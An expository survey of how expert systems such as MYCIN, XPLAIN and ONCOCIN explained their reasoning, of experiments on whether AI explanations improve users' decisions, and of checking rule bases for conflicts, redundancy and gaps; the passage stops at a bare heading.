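The goal is to anticipate drug toxicity. The rationale is that a finding causes a dangerous change that an increased level of the drug also causes. The method is to reduce the dose if the finding exists and otherwise maintain it.

XPLAIN's automatic programmer, the Writer, begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It finds the principle for that goal, searches the domain model for everything that fits the principle's rationale, and finds two matches, high calcium and low potassium. It makes a copy of the principle's method for each, turning one general instruction into two specific ones. It then works out how to detect low potassium and how to reduce a dose, and continues until it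 reaches basic operations such as multiplication. The finished tree of goals, from the most general to the most basic, is called the refinement structure.

XPLAIN generates its explanations from this structure. When the adviser asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?", it replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks the same about calcium, the adviser gives a shorter answer that points out the analogy with potassium. XPLAIN also marks steps that are only bookkeeping and leaves them out of explanations for medical users.

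Rebuilding the adviser exposed a mistake. The old version treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. Swartout could not fit it to the new principle, because its effect did not add to the others as the principle required. He returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. It belonged in the part of the program that models excretion. An explanation produced by translating the old code would have described the faulty step accurately without showing that it was wrong. This is only one error, found by the system's own designer, but it is direct evidence that having to justify a program can improve it.

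XPLAIN justified the direction of a dose change better than its size. The old adviser multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10. In one of XPLAIN's examples, the threshold is 11 and the factor is 0.8, so a calcium level of 13 reduces the dose from 0.25 to 0.20. The causal explanation about automaticity fits both versions equally well, so it would not help a physician who wondered whether the reduction was too large. The explanation routines also could not describe the test that had excluded myxedema, even though that test involved a medical question, whether two effects add together.

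Swartout had planned to construct the record by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He found that the main difficulty was representing the knowledge, and that once he had represented it well enough to explain the program, generating the program was not much harder. He had rebuilt only part of one adviser in a narrow field, without the routines that assess whether the patient is improving or the model of excretion.

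The Explainable Expert Systems project carried the idea further. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (1985), Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that systems were hard to maintain and explained themselves poorly because builders did not record the knowledge and reasoning behind the design. Recording all of it would have been daunting, so the project concentrated on what good explanations needed, including the reasons for actions, general strategies for solving problems, and the meanings of the system's terms. Questions about meaning had also come up in the 1979 trials, but XPLAIN did not attempt to answer them. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function meant normal, or abnormal but unchanging.

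The program itself could also use recorded reasons. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) used them to trace a failure to the beliefs that might have caused it.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

A specialist and a first-year student need different amounts of detail, so a full causal account is not always a good one. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that adjusts the detail to the user. Users rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentions the concepts in its causal network whose complexity scores lie between that rating and two points above it.

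One example is how hyperparathyroidism, an overactive parathyroid gland, causes kidney stones. A user at level 3 reads that it causes hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood), which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises from 5 to 7, and the program adds the breakdown of bone (complexity 6) and the extra calcium in the urine (7). A separate importance score keeps key ideas in the explanation. Hypercalcemia has a complexity of only 3, but its importance is 8, so a user at level 6 still sees it. When the program skips a concept, it joins the neighbouring ones with a broader statement, so the short answer is less complete than the long one but does not contradict it.

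The prototype also distinguished between reasoning from effect to cause and reasoning from cause to effect. Raised bilirubin (a product of broken-down red blood cells) in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's blood cells are breaking down. The program reasoned from the bilirubin to the breakdown, but it explained the inference in the opposite order, which is clearer. It described how the breakdown of the cells leads to bilirubin in the fluid, then listed other possible sources of the bilirubin, which make the inference uncertain.

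All these scores came from the system's builder, who had to guess what a typical user at each level would know. In 1989, in work that grew out of Explainable Expert Systems, Moore and Swartout instead treated explanation as a dialogue in which the user's reaction to one answer helps determine the next. Their program recorded what each answer was meant to achieve, so it could interpret a follow-up question in context or try again when the user had not understood. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) drew on several years of building such a facility.

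By 1993 Clancey too thought his early work had been wrong to treat explanation as transferring knowledge from an expert program to an ignorant user. He now described it as a kind of negotiation. He also thought a justification should record the design decision behind a rule, including what was wrong with the previous version, so that people could keep improving the rules. He no longer saw it as objective proof that the rule was correct. He wrote that if he could start again, he would ask medical students to find cases that defeated MYCIN and explain why it failed.

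### Reconstructive explanation

The methods described so far draw their explanations from knowledge that the program used, or that somebody used to build it. Wick and Thompson proposed a looser connection in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989). They argued that existing facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it, because a trace lists the detailed steps of a solution. An effective explanation often has to reorganize those steps substantially and bring in additional knowledge. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem and assigned it to a second system that could also solve the original problem. The second system's explanation might reach the same conclusion by a different path from the first program's. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) developed the proposal at greater length.

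Human experts offer some support for the idea that an explanation need not follow the original reasoning. Clancey observed that physicians reach many diagnoses through quick associations, then check them with a causal argument. A physician who has decided that a patient has pneumonia can then explain that the bacteria in the blood came from the lungs. Few patients or colleagues would object that she thought of it in a different order. The order of a program's steps may also be a poor guide to the subject, as when MYCIN's questions followed the numbering of its rules.

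Teachers sometimes simplify on purpose. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited the explanation, but Clancey still thought it a useful memory aid. Swartout suggested that XPLAIN might tell such "white lies" by first describing an older, simpler version of the program. He wanted the system to record the differences between the versions so that it could later tell the user how the current one really worked.

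The objection to reconstruction is that it can hide the program's mistakes. Suppose the old Digitalis Advisor had a reconstructive explainer with good medical knowledge, and a physician asked why the dose is lower for a patient with myxedema. The explainer could answer that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys. This is true and the physician would find it convincing, but the program had lowered the dose because it misclassified myxedema as a sensitivity. The more medical knowledge the explainer had, the less likely the physician would be to discover the error. She would also have no warning that the faulty step might produce the wrong dose for other patients.

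Swartout had raised a related worry about canned text, explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code. If somebody changes the code but forgets to update the text, the program will give a reason for something it no longer does. A reconstructive explainer that can solve the problem independently has the same weakness, and its explanations are more persuasive. Wick and Thompson's explainer reduced this danger by taking the program's line of reasoning as one of its inputs, but did not remove it, because the method allows substantial changes to that line. The same objection applies to explanations produced after the fact for learned models.

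A reconstruction is therefore safer as a description of the subject than as evidence about the program. It may help a physician judge whether the advice makes medical sense, but to decide whether to trust the program on her next patient, she needs some account of what the program actually did.

### What each method costs and what it can answer

*Explaining reasoning*, an overview of the field, compares types of explanation by the knowledge they require. A trace needs only the existing rule base. An explanation of strategy requires a system that can reason about its own activity, such as the order of its tasks. A "deep" explanation needs a causal model of the subject. The methods in this section also differ in the knowledge they require.

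| Method | What the builder must add | Question it answers best | Connection to what the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace (MYCIN) | A record of the rules used, and templates to translate them | Which rule led to this? | Direct, because it displays the rules that ran |
| Explicit strategy (NEOMYCIN) | General metarules and a labelled classification of diseases | Why ask this now? | Direct, because the metarules control the program |
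| Generated program (XPLAIN) | A domain model, general principles and an automatic programmer | Why is this step reasonable? | Close, because the reasons produced the code |
| Adjusted detail (Wallis and Shortliffe) | A causal network with scores for complexity and importance | How does this cause that, at my level? | Close, although it omits steps and may add stored text |
| Reconstruction (Wick and Thompson) | A second problem-solver with its own knowledge | Why does this conclusion make sense? | Loose, because it may follow another path |

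A trace is easy to produce only if the program already consists of readable rules. For a small system whose users are also its builders, a trace may be all anyone needs. Support knowledge is hard to add later, as NEOMYCIN's builders found when they went back to the rule authors. XPLAIN avoided that work, but its builder had to state the medical knowledge in general form before there was any program to run. Stating a field's knowledge this way may be impossible if the field is large or its specialists cannot say why a rule holds.

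A faithful explanation can also rest on wrong facts, whatever method produces it. XPLAIN could report exactly which causal facts had led to a step, but a person had entered those facts and could have made mistakes. Because XPLAIN showed the facts, physicians could dispute them, though they would not necessarily do so. Swartout's 1979 trials collected users' questions but did not measure whether better answers helped them, which only experiments with users could establish.

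## Finding out whether explanations help users

Buchanan and Shortliffe expected explanations to make physicians more willing to accept a program's advice. Improving the program could not confirm this, because it was a prediction about people. The Stanford group began by asking physicians what they wanted.

### What physicians said they wanted

In August 1980 Stanford held a tutorial on medical computing, taught by 15 physicians and computer scientists who were building consultation systems. About a month before the course, Teach and Shortliffe sent everyone who had registered a questionnaire, which they describe in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981). Eighty-five physicians completed it, 90% of those registered. For comparison, the researchers mailed it to 149 physicians chosen at random from Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated practices nearby, and 61 replied, for a combined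 sample of 146.

One part of the questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation system. Respondents marked how much they agreed with each, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| The system should... | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | .80 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 | .81 |
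| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | .99 | .94 |
| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | .85 | .99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | .84 | 1.02 |
| display common sense | .75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thinking | .64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | .46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | .35 | 1.19 |
| respond to voice, without typing | .26 | 1.23 |
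| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | .26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −.80 | 1.13 |

Physicians ranked explanation first and agreed about it more closely than about any other item. They disagreed much more about whether a system must never make a wrong diagnosis, and on average they did not require this.

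Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was, but the ratings do not support so strong a claim. A physician who does not insist on a perfect program may still care a lot about how often it is wrong. Respondents were never asked to choose between an accurate program that gives no reasons and a less accurate one that does. They were also rating a list that researchers had drawn up from the design issues of the day.

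The sample was also unusual, since all the respondents had either signed up for a course on medical computing or worked in or around one university. The researchers concede in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. The bias probably affected the answers about demands less than other parts of the questionnaire. People who had registered for the course, and academic physicians, had higher expectations of consultation systems than private practitioners did, but the groups hardly differed in their demands. This gives some support to the ranking, although nobody knows what the 88 physicians who did not return the mailed questionnaire would have answered.

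A larger difficulty is that physicians who tick a box in favour of explanations may not take the time to type WHY in the middle of a consultation. Of the physicians surveyed, 46% reported no computing experience at all, so many were rating a kind of program they had never used. Clinicians today express a similar wish for explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate.

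### When people ask for an explanation

Dhaliwal (1993), in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, pointed out that builders since MYCIN had assumed that explanations were needed, without evidence that users consulted them or benefited from them. "Knowledge-based system" is a broader term for programs like expert systems. Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgments with such a system. Before giving its advice, the system offered explanations of how it used the information in general. Afterwards, it offered explanations of the particular recommendation.

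The participants used explanations that came after the advice significantly more than those that came before it. They also asked for Why and How explanations more than for explanations of strategy, the kind Clancey had worked to make possible in NEOMYCIN. Experts and novices opened a similar proportion of the explanations but preferred different types.

People also asked for explanations most often when they moderately agreed with the system, and least often when they agreed with it very much or very little. Perhaps users who agree see no need to check, and those who strongly disagree have already dismissed the advice. If physicians behave the same way, an explanation facility has a serious weakness as a safeguard, because a physician who shares the program's mistaken view would be among the least likely to check its reasoning.

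Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments of the period. They found that explanations matter to users who notice an anomaly, want to learn, or need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the task. Users will not consult explanations that take too much effort to reach, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically where they would not be obtrusive. A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, compared optional with automatic explanations and found that even a single keystroke may affect whether a user looks at an explanation.

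Mao (1995), in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, tested ease of access more directly. Twenty-six professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a financial analysis problem with one of two systems that contained the same information. One system presented its explanations as ordinary text and the other as hypertext, with links to the underlying knowledge. Novices and experts using hypertext requested more of these deep explanations, and the hypertext group made more accurate decisions. About 37% of their requests for deep explanations came while they were making a judgment, when the information could still change it. The experiment is one of the better arguments for support knowledge, since the groups differed in how easily they could reach the same knowledge.

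### Agreement and accuracy in the expert-system experiments

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed that researchers distinguish four possible effects of explanations: on how people use the explanations, what they learn, their opinion of the system, and the decisions they make. The distinction is useful because researchers who measure one of these effects may learn little about the others.

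The best-known experiment of the period measured users' opinions. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated diagnostic system. Its explanations were traces, justifications and accounts of strategy, roughly the kinds that MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN produced. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something people want.

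The increase in acceptance does not show that the auditors judged the advice more accurately. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and nobody can readily verify whether they are correct. In such a field, the increase might mean that the auditors recognized good advice or that a well-argued case persuaded them. A justification might have persuaded them to accept bad advice too.

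Dhaliwal's experiment measured both the accuracy of users' judgments and how useful they thought the system was. Greater use of the explanations given after the advice improved accuracy but had no effect on ratings of usefulness. Greater use of the explanations given before the advice was associated with higher ratings but no gain in accuracy. A designer who relied on the ratings would therefore have chosen the explanations that did not improve accuracy.

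Evidence from outside the laboratory was scarcer. Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. Those who consulted explanations more often were better at solving problems, and some of the evidence suggested that this was particularly so when the task required them to work jointly with the system. This is encouraging, but careful people may both read more explanations and solve problems better.

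### Right advice and wrong advice

Researchers have since asked the same question about models trained on data. Whether these models' explanations are faithful is a separate question. Recent experiments usually compare people who see only the program's answer with people who also see reasons for it. The better ones analyse cases where the answer was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

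The separation is necessary because explanations can raise average accuracy without making people better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that, on a task with two possible answers, explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the program's answer, whether or not it is correct. If the program is right 80% of the time, people gain 8 points of accuracy from accepting more right answers and lose 2 from accepting more wrong ones, a net gain of 6. If the program is right only 40% of the time, the same explanations reduce their accuracy by 2 points.

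Several experiments have found something close to this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model, a program that can write fluent prose after being trained on text. People relied on the predictions more when they read these explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right.

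Whether an explanation helps users depends partly on its content. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared one-sided explanations with explanations that gave reasons for and against the answer. When the model was wrong, the odds that a user accepted its answer were about 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanations. Davis's reason for not flattering MYCIN also applies here, because a user deciding whether to trust an answer is in much the same position as a programmer looking for a bug.

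Other results favour explanations more clearly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the model's prediction answered 48.5% correctly, and those who also saw the language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly. The second group agreed more often with correct predictions (89.2% against 62.5%) and recovered more often from incorrect ones (47.5% against 27.5%), though they still failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors. Explanations written by experts helped less than the model's own. One likely reason the explanations helped is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text, an advantage physicians seldom have.

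### Experiments with clinicians

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model that gave explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. A later paper, *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports a fall of 11.3% for biased predictions. If it is the same trial, the biased advice caused the harm and the explanations did little to reduce it.

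Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without help. The other three saw advice from the language model GPT-4, given as a diagnosis alone, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Those who saw the list were not significantly more accurate than the unaided group.

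Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but hardly at all when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis accepted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text that came with it was correct. Those who saw the list accepted a wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time.

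The model was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. The step-by-step group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The step-by-step format may well have helped, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from better scrutiny of the advice.

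The average can also hide opposite effects on individuals. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. With the model's predictions, their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7. When they could also see explanations, which compared parts of the image with images from the model's training, the error fell to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant. Some clinicians did better with the explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted which. The clinicians became more confident, but they did not report more trust in the model.

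A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a modest benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists used a system that explained its diagnoses by pointing to the features of a skin lesion that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. They had seen the same images in the first phase, so part of the gain may have come from seeing them a second time.

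Experience seems to protect users somewhat against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the program uncritically, while experienced physicians were more resilient to wrong advice. It also concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, describes a study that deliberately varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations improved how clinicians handled it overall.

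### What a test of an explanation should measure

The most important measure is whether the person reaches a better decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that Clancey co-wrote, recommends judging the performance of the person and the machine together, since neither alone shows whether the explanation worked. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the comparison group should receive the same advice without it.

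Users' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring their performance. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed between them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that making people deliberate can reduce over-reliance even though they like it less. Opinions can still be informative. In the ultrasound study, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful were generally those whose estimates had improved, but they could say so only after using the explanations, and the study had only ten clinicians.

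A test must also include enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. Nicolson and colleagues score reliance by comparing the person with the model on each case. Reliance is appropriate if the person relies on the model when it is more accurate than they are and doesn't when it is less accurate. Ignoring a more accurate model is under-reliance, and following a less accurate one is over-reliance. The clinicians' reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which again was not a significant difference.

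Researchers can also test whether users rely on an explanation's content by falsifying it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians first chose an insulin dose unaided and then saw the model's recommended dose. In the last step they also saw an explanation that the researchers had scrambled so that it attached the wrong weights to the patient's characteristics, and nobody told them it was faulty. If clinicians accept the dose as readily with a scrambled explanation as with the real one, they are not using the explanation's content to check the advice.

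## Checking a rule base for conflicts, redundancy and gaps

An explanation can expose a bad rule only when somebody runs a case that uses it. Davis's TEIRESIAS had the same limit, because it worked back from a wrong diagnosis to the rules behind it. Even hundreds of test cases could seldom guarantee that a rule base was free of errors. The builders of ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser, wanted a check that needed only the rules, because they could not try even simple patients until they had encoded much of the knowledge. They had to design the inference engine and the form of the rules as well, whereas someone using EMYCIN, the reusable part of MYCIN, started with a working engine and could hold a consultation with only a few rules.

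In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that checks a rule base for conflicts, redundancy and gaps. They expected errors from several sources. A specialist's knowledge may be incomplete or partly wrong. If the specialist does not understand computers and the programmer does not understand medicine, neither may notice a misunderstanding until the program gives a wrong answer. People also make typing mistakes.

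### Four kinds of anomaly

The program looks for four patterns in the rules:

- **Conflict:** two rules succeed in the same situation and reach conflicting conclusions.
- **Redundancy:** two rules succeed in the same situation and reach the same conclusion.
- **Subsumption:** two rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions. Whenever the stricter rule succeeds, the looser one succeeds too.
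- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a conclusion, and no rule supplies it.

A program can find these patterns without knowing any medicine. ONCOCIN's rules have templates like MYCIN's, which identify the parameter (the item the rule is about) and its value. Each function also has a description of its meaning, so the checker can work out which values make a rule succeed.

Three features of ONCOCIN made checking its rules easier. It had no certainty factors, so each parameter had one definite value. Once a rule had set that value, the engine tried no further rules for the parameter. Each rule also named its context (the drugs or drug combinations it applied to), so the checker never had to compare rules for unrelated treatments.

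The engine first tries initial rules, which give a value by definition, then normal rules, and finally default rules, which supply the usual value if nothing else has succeeded.

The checker works in four steps:

1. It groups the rules so that each group draws conclusions about one parameter in one context.
2. It lists all the parameters that appear in the conditions of that group.
3. It makes a table of every possible combination of values for those parameters, and enters the rules that would succeed for each combination and the value each rule would conclude.
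4. It marks conflicts, redundancy, subsumption and combinations that have no rule, and prints the table with a summary.

TEIRESIAS judged a new rule by its resemblance to existing ones. The ONCOCIN checker allowed a rule to omit some of the conditions used in its group of rules, and required only that at least one rule cover each combination of those conditions.

### The cytoxan table

The published example concerns cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug given as part of a combination called CVP. A builder has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the change introduced errors. Seven rules set the "current attenuated dose", the dose after any reduction.

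The rules use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for an unreduced dose, the number of the current chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The last two are whole numbers, but 1 is the only value that appears in any rule, so the checker groups all other values as "other". Three conditions with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table below restates the checker's output, with doses in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

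| Combination | Good blood counts? | First cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that succeed, and the dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80: 250; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | none |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67: 250, reduced for low counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | none |
| C4 | no | yes | no | no rule | missing rule |
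| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | none |
| C6 | no | no | yes | 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | none |
| C8 | no | no | no | no rule | missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 give different doses in C1, but they do not conflict, because Rule 76 is a default rule. The engine reaches it only if all the normal rules have failed, and here Rule 80 succeeds first. The same is true of Rules 82 and 76 in C5.

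Rules 600 and 69 are both normal rules, so their conflict in C6 is real. If a patient's previous dose was 200 and her blood counts call for half the dose, Rule 600 gives 200 and Rule 69 gives 100. The engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, so her dose would depend on which rule it tried first. Rule 600 gives the same dose as Rule 82, which is for patients with good counts, so whoever wrote Rule 600 may have reversed its blood-count condition. The checker cannot determine this, so the builder has to ask the oncologist which rule is right.

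C4 and C8 have no rule. Both describe patients with low blood counts who are not in their first cycle since radiation. C8 is probably an ordinary situation, since chemotherapy lowers blood counts. Rule 76 does not apply because it requires good counts. For each gap, the checker can write the missing rule in English or LISP, with its conditions filled in and the dose left blank. If a specialist thinks the rule makes sense, they supply the dose and the builder adds the rule to the rule base.

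The table also shows that the checker can miss errors. In C3, the only rule adds 50 to the previous dose, but the patient is in the first cycle of this chemotherapy and may not have a previous dose. The checker reports nothing because a rule covers the combination. It would also miss 2,500 typed for 250 in Rule 80, since no other normal rule applies in C1.

Default values can hide gaps too. A second published table shows how far to reduce the dose of DTIC, a drug in another combination, when the white-cell count is low. Rule 33 gives 25 percent of the dose for a count from 1.5 up to 2.0 thousand, and Rule 24 gives 50 percent for a higher range. The default is 100 percent. Neither rule covers counts below 1.5 thousand, so if these were the only rules, the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. Other rules in ONCOCIN presumably postponed treatment for such patients. The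 checker found no problems in this table, apparently because the default applies wherever no rule does.

### When an anomaly is harmless

In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) describe anomalies as symptoms of probable errors. Whether an anomaly is an error depends on how the inference engine uses the rules and on facts about the subject the system covers.

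Redundant rules in ONCOCIN are harmless at first. The patient in C2 gets the same dose whichever of Rules 667 and 67 the engine tries first. But the rules can conflict if somebody changes one and forgets the other. If an oncologist lowered the starting dose in Rule 667 from 250 to 200, for example, C2 would become a conflict like the one in C6.

In a system with certainty factors, redundancy distorts the advice immediately. Suppose a rule base contains two copies of a rule with a factor of .8. When both succeed on the same evidence, the usual formula combines their factors to give .8 + .8 × .2 = .96. The conclusion is now rated almost certain, although the specialist thought it only well supported and the patient's findings have not changed.

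Subsumption is harder to judge. In *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* (1986), van Soest discussed a pair of rules in which one finding supports a conclusion at .3, and the same finding together with another supports it at .8. When both findings are present, both rules succeed and the total is .86. The specialist may have wanted this. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their article, that an expert might deliberately write a stricter rule to add a little weight to a looser one. But if the expert meant .8 to be the whole weight of the two findings, the first finding has been counted twice. Van Soest's usual remedy was to add a condition to the weaker rule so that it applies only when the second finding is absent.

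The looser rule may also be the faulty one. Preece and colleagues describe cases where a rule looks redundant only because the author of another rule left out a condition. Suppose one rule concludes meningitis from fever and a stiff neck, and another concludes it from fever alone. A builder who deletes the stricter rule as redundant will keep the faulty one. But some builders write such pairs on purpose, placing the specific rule first so that the general rule acts as a default. Preece and colleagues would have a checker report these pairs anyway, because the arrangement fails if somebody moves the rules to an engine that tries them in a different order.

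Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of the three inconsistencies that was certain to be a true error. This is reasonable for ONCOCIN, where a dose has one value, but it does not hold for every rule-based system. MYCIN's Rule 037 supports both the Enterobacteriaceae and *Pseudomonas*, with different factors, because the program is meant to weigh rival possibilities. Van Soest similarly notes that a rule requiring a plant to be both blue and yellow is absurd only if the system's definition of colour allows a single value. A rule requiring fewer than six leaves and more than seven cannot succeed under any definition.

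Checks for missing rules produce the most false alarms, because many combinations cannot occur. A checker that crosses sex with pregnancy will report a missing rule for pregnant men, and one that crosses age with alcoholism will report one for alcoholic infants. The form of the rules does not distinguish these gaps from C8. Suwa and colleagues therefore wanted the checker to display possible errors, let an expert identify the real ones, and store the reasons to make later checks more accurate. When they wrote, they had not yet built the part that would store facts about impossible combinations. Preece and colleagues call such combinations impermissible sets and expect the specialist to declare them. The specialist need not list them all beforehand, because each round of checking will reveal more.

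### How the tables grow

The cytoxan table resembles the decision table, an older way of setting out rules. BRCommunity's *Quality by Design* describes a kind of decision table in which every possible case appears in exactly one column, with its action below. The author of such a table can see at once whether any case lacks an action or has two. ONCOCIN's builders wrote their rules one at a time and the checker built the table from them afterwards, so a combination could end up with two normal rules or none.

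The difficulty is the table's size, which doubles with each added yes/no condition because every existing row must appear once with "yes" and once with "no". Three conditions give 8 rows, 10 give 1,024, and 20 give 1,048,576. Conditions with more than two values make the table grow faster. The checker can split a large table into smaller ones by holding some conditions constant, which makes each part easier to read but leaves the total number of rows the same.

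Finding conflicts and redundancy takes much less computation than finding gaps, because the checker only has to compare the rules in pairs. A group of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the seven cytoxan rules require 21 comparisons, and a group of 500 would require 124,750, which a computer can easily make. A computer may also be able to search a million rows for gaps, but a specialist would then have to review the gaps it reported, many of which might be impossible cases.

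ONCOCIN avoided this problem because its protocols divide the knowledge into small parts. A rule about cytoxan in CVP shares a table only with other rules about the dose of that drug in that combination, and few conditions affect that dose. Many expert systems lack such divisions. In two of Preece and colleagues' rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, more than 90% of the rules drew conclusions about the same parameter. Grouping the rules would have put almost all of them in one table, with every condition that any of them used.

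Stachowitz and Chang's *Completeness checking of expert systems* (1991) described it as well known that purely mechanical checking for gaps was not feasible, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of distinct conditions. They proposed using knowledge about the subject to reduce the search. This loses some of the appeal of mechanical checking, since a specialist has to supply that knowledge, and a mistake in it could exclude a real gap from the search.

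The method is still useful for small groups of rules. The software company Progress documents a Completeness Checker for business rules that calculates every combination of condition values, compares the list with the existing rules, and adds the missing ones with their actions left blank. In *TestYourself answers for Logical analysis and optimization*, Progress repeats the old warning that the added rules may cover combinations that cannot occur in real data, and advises rule writers to disable those.

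### CHECK

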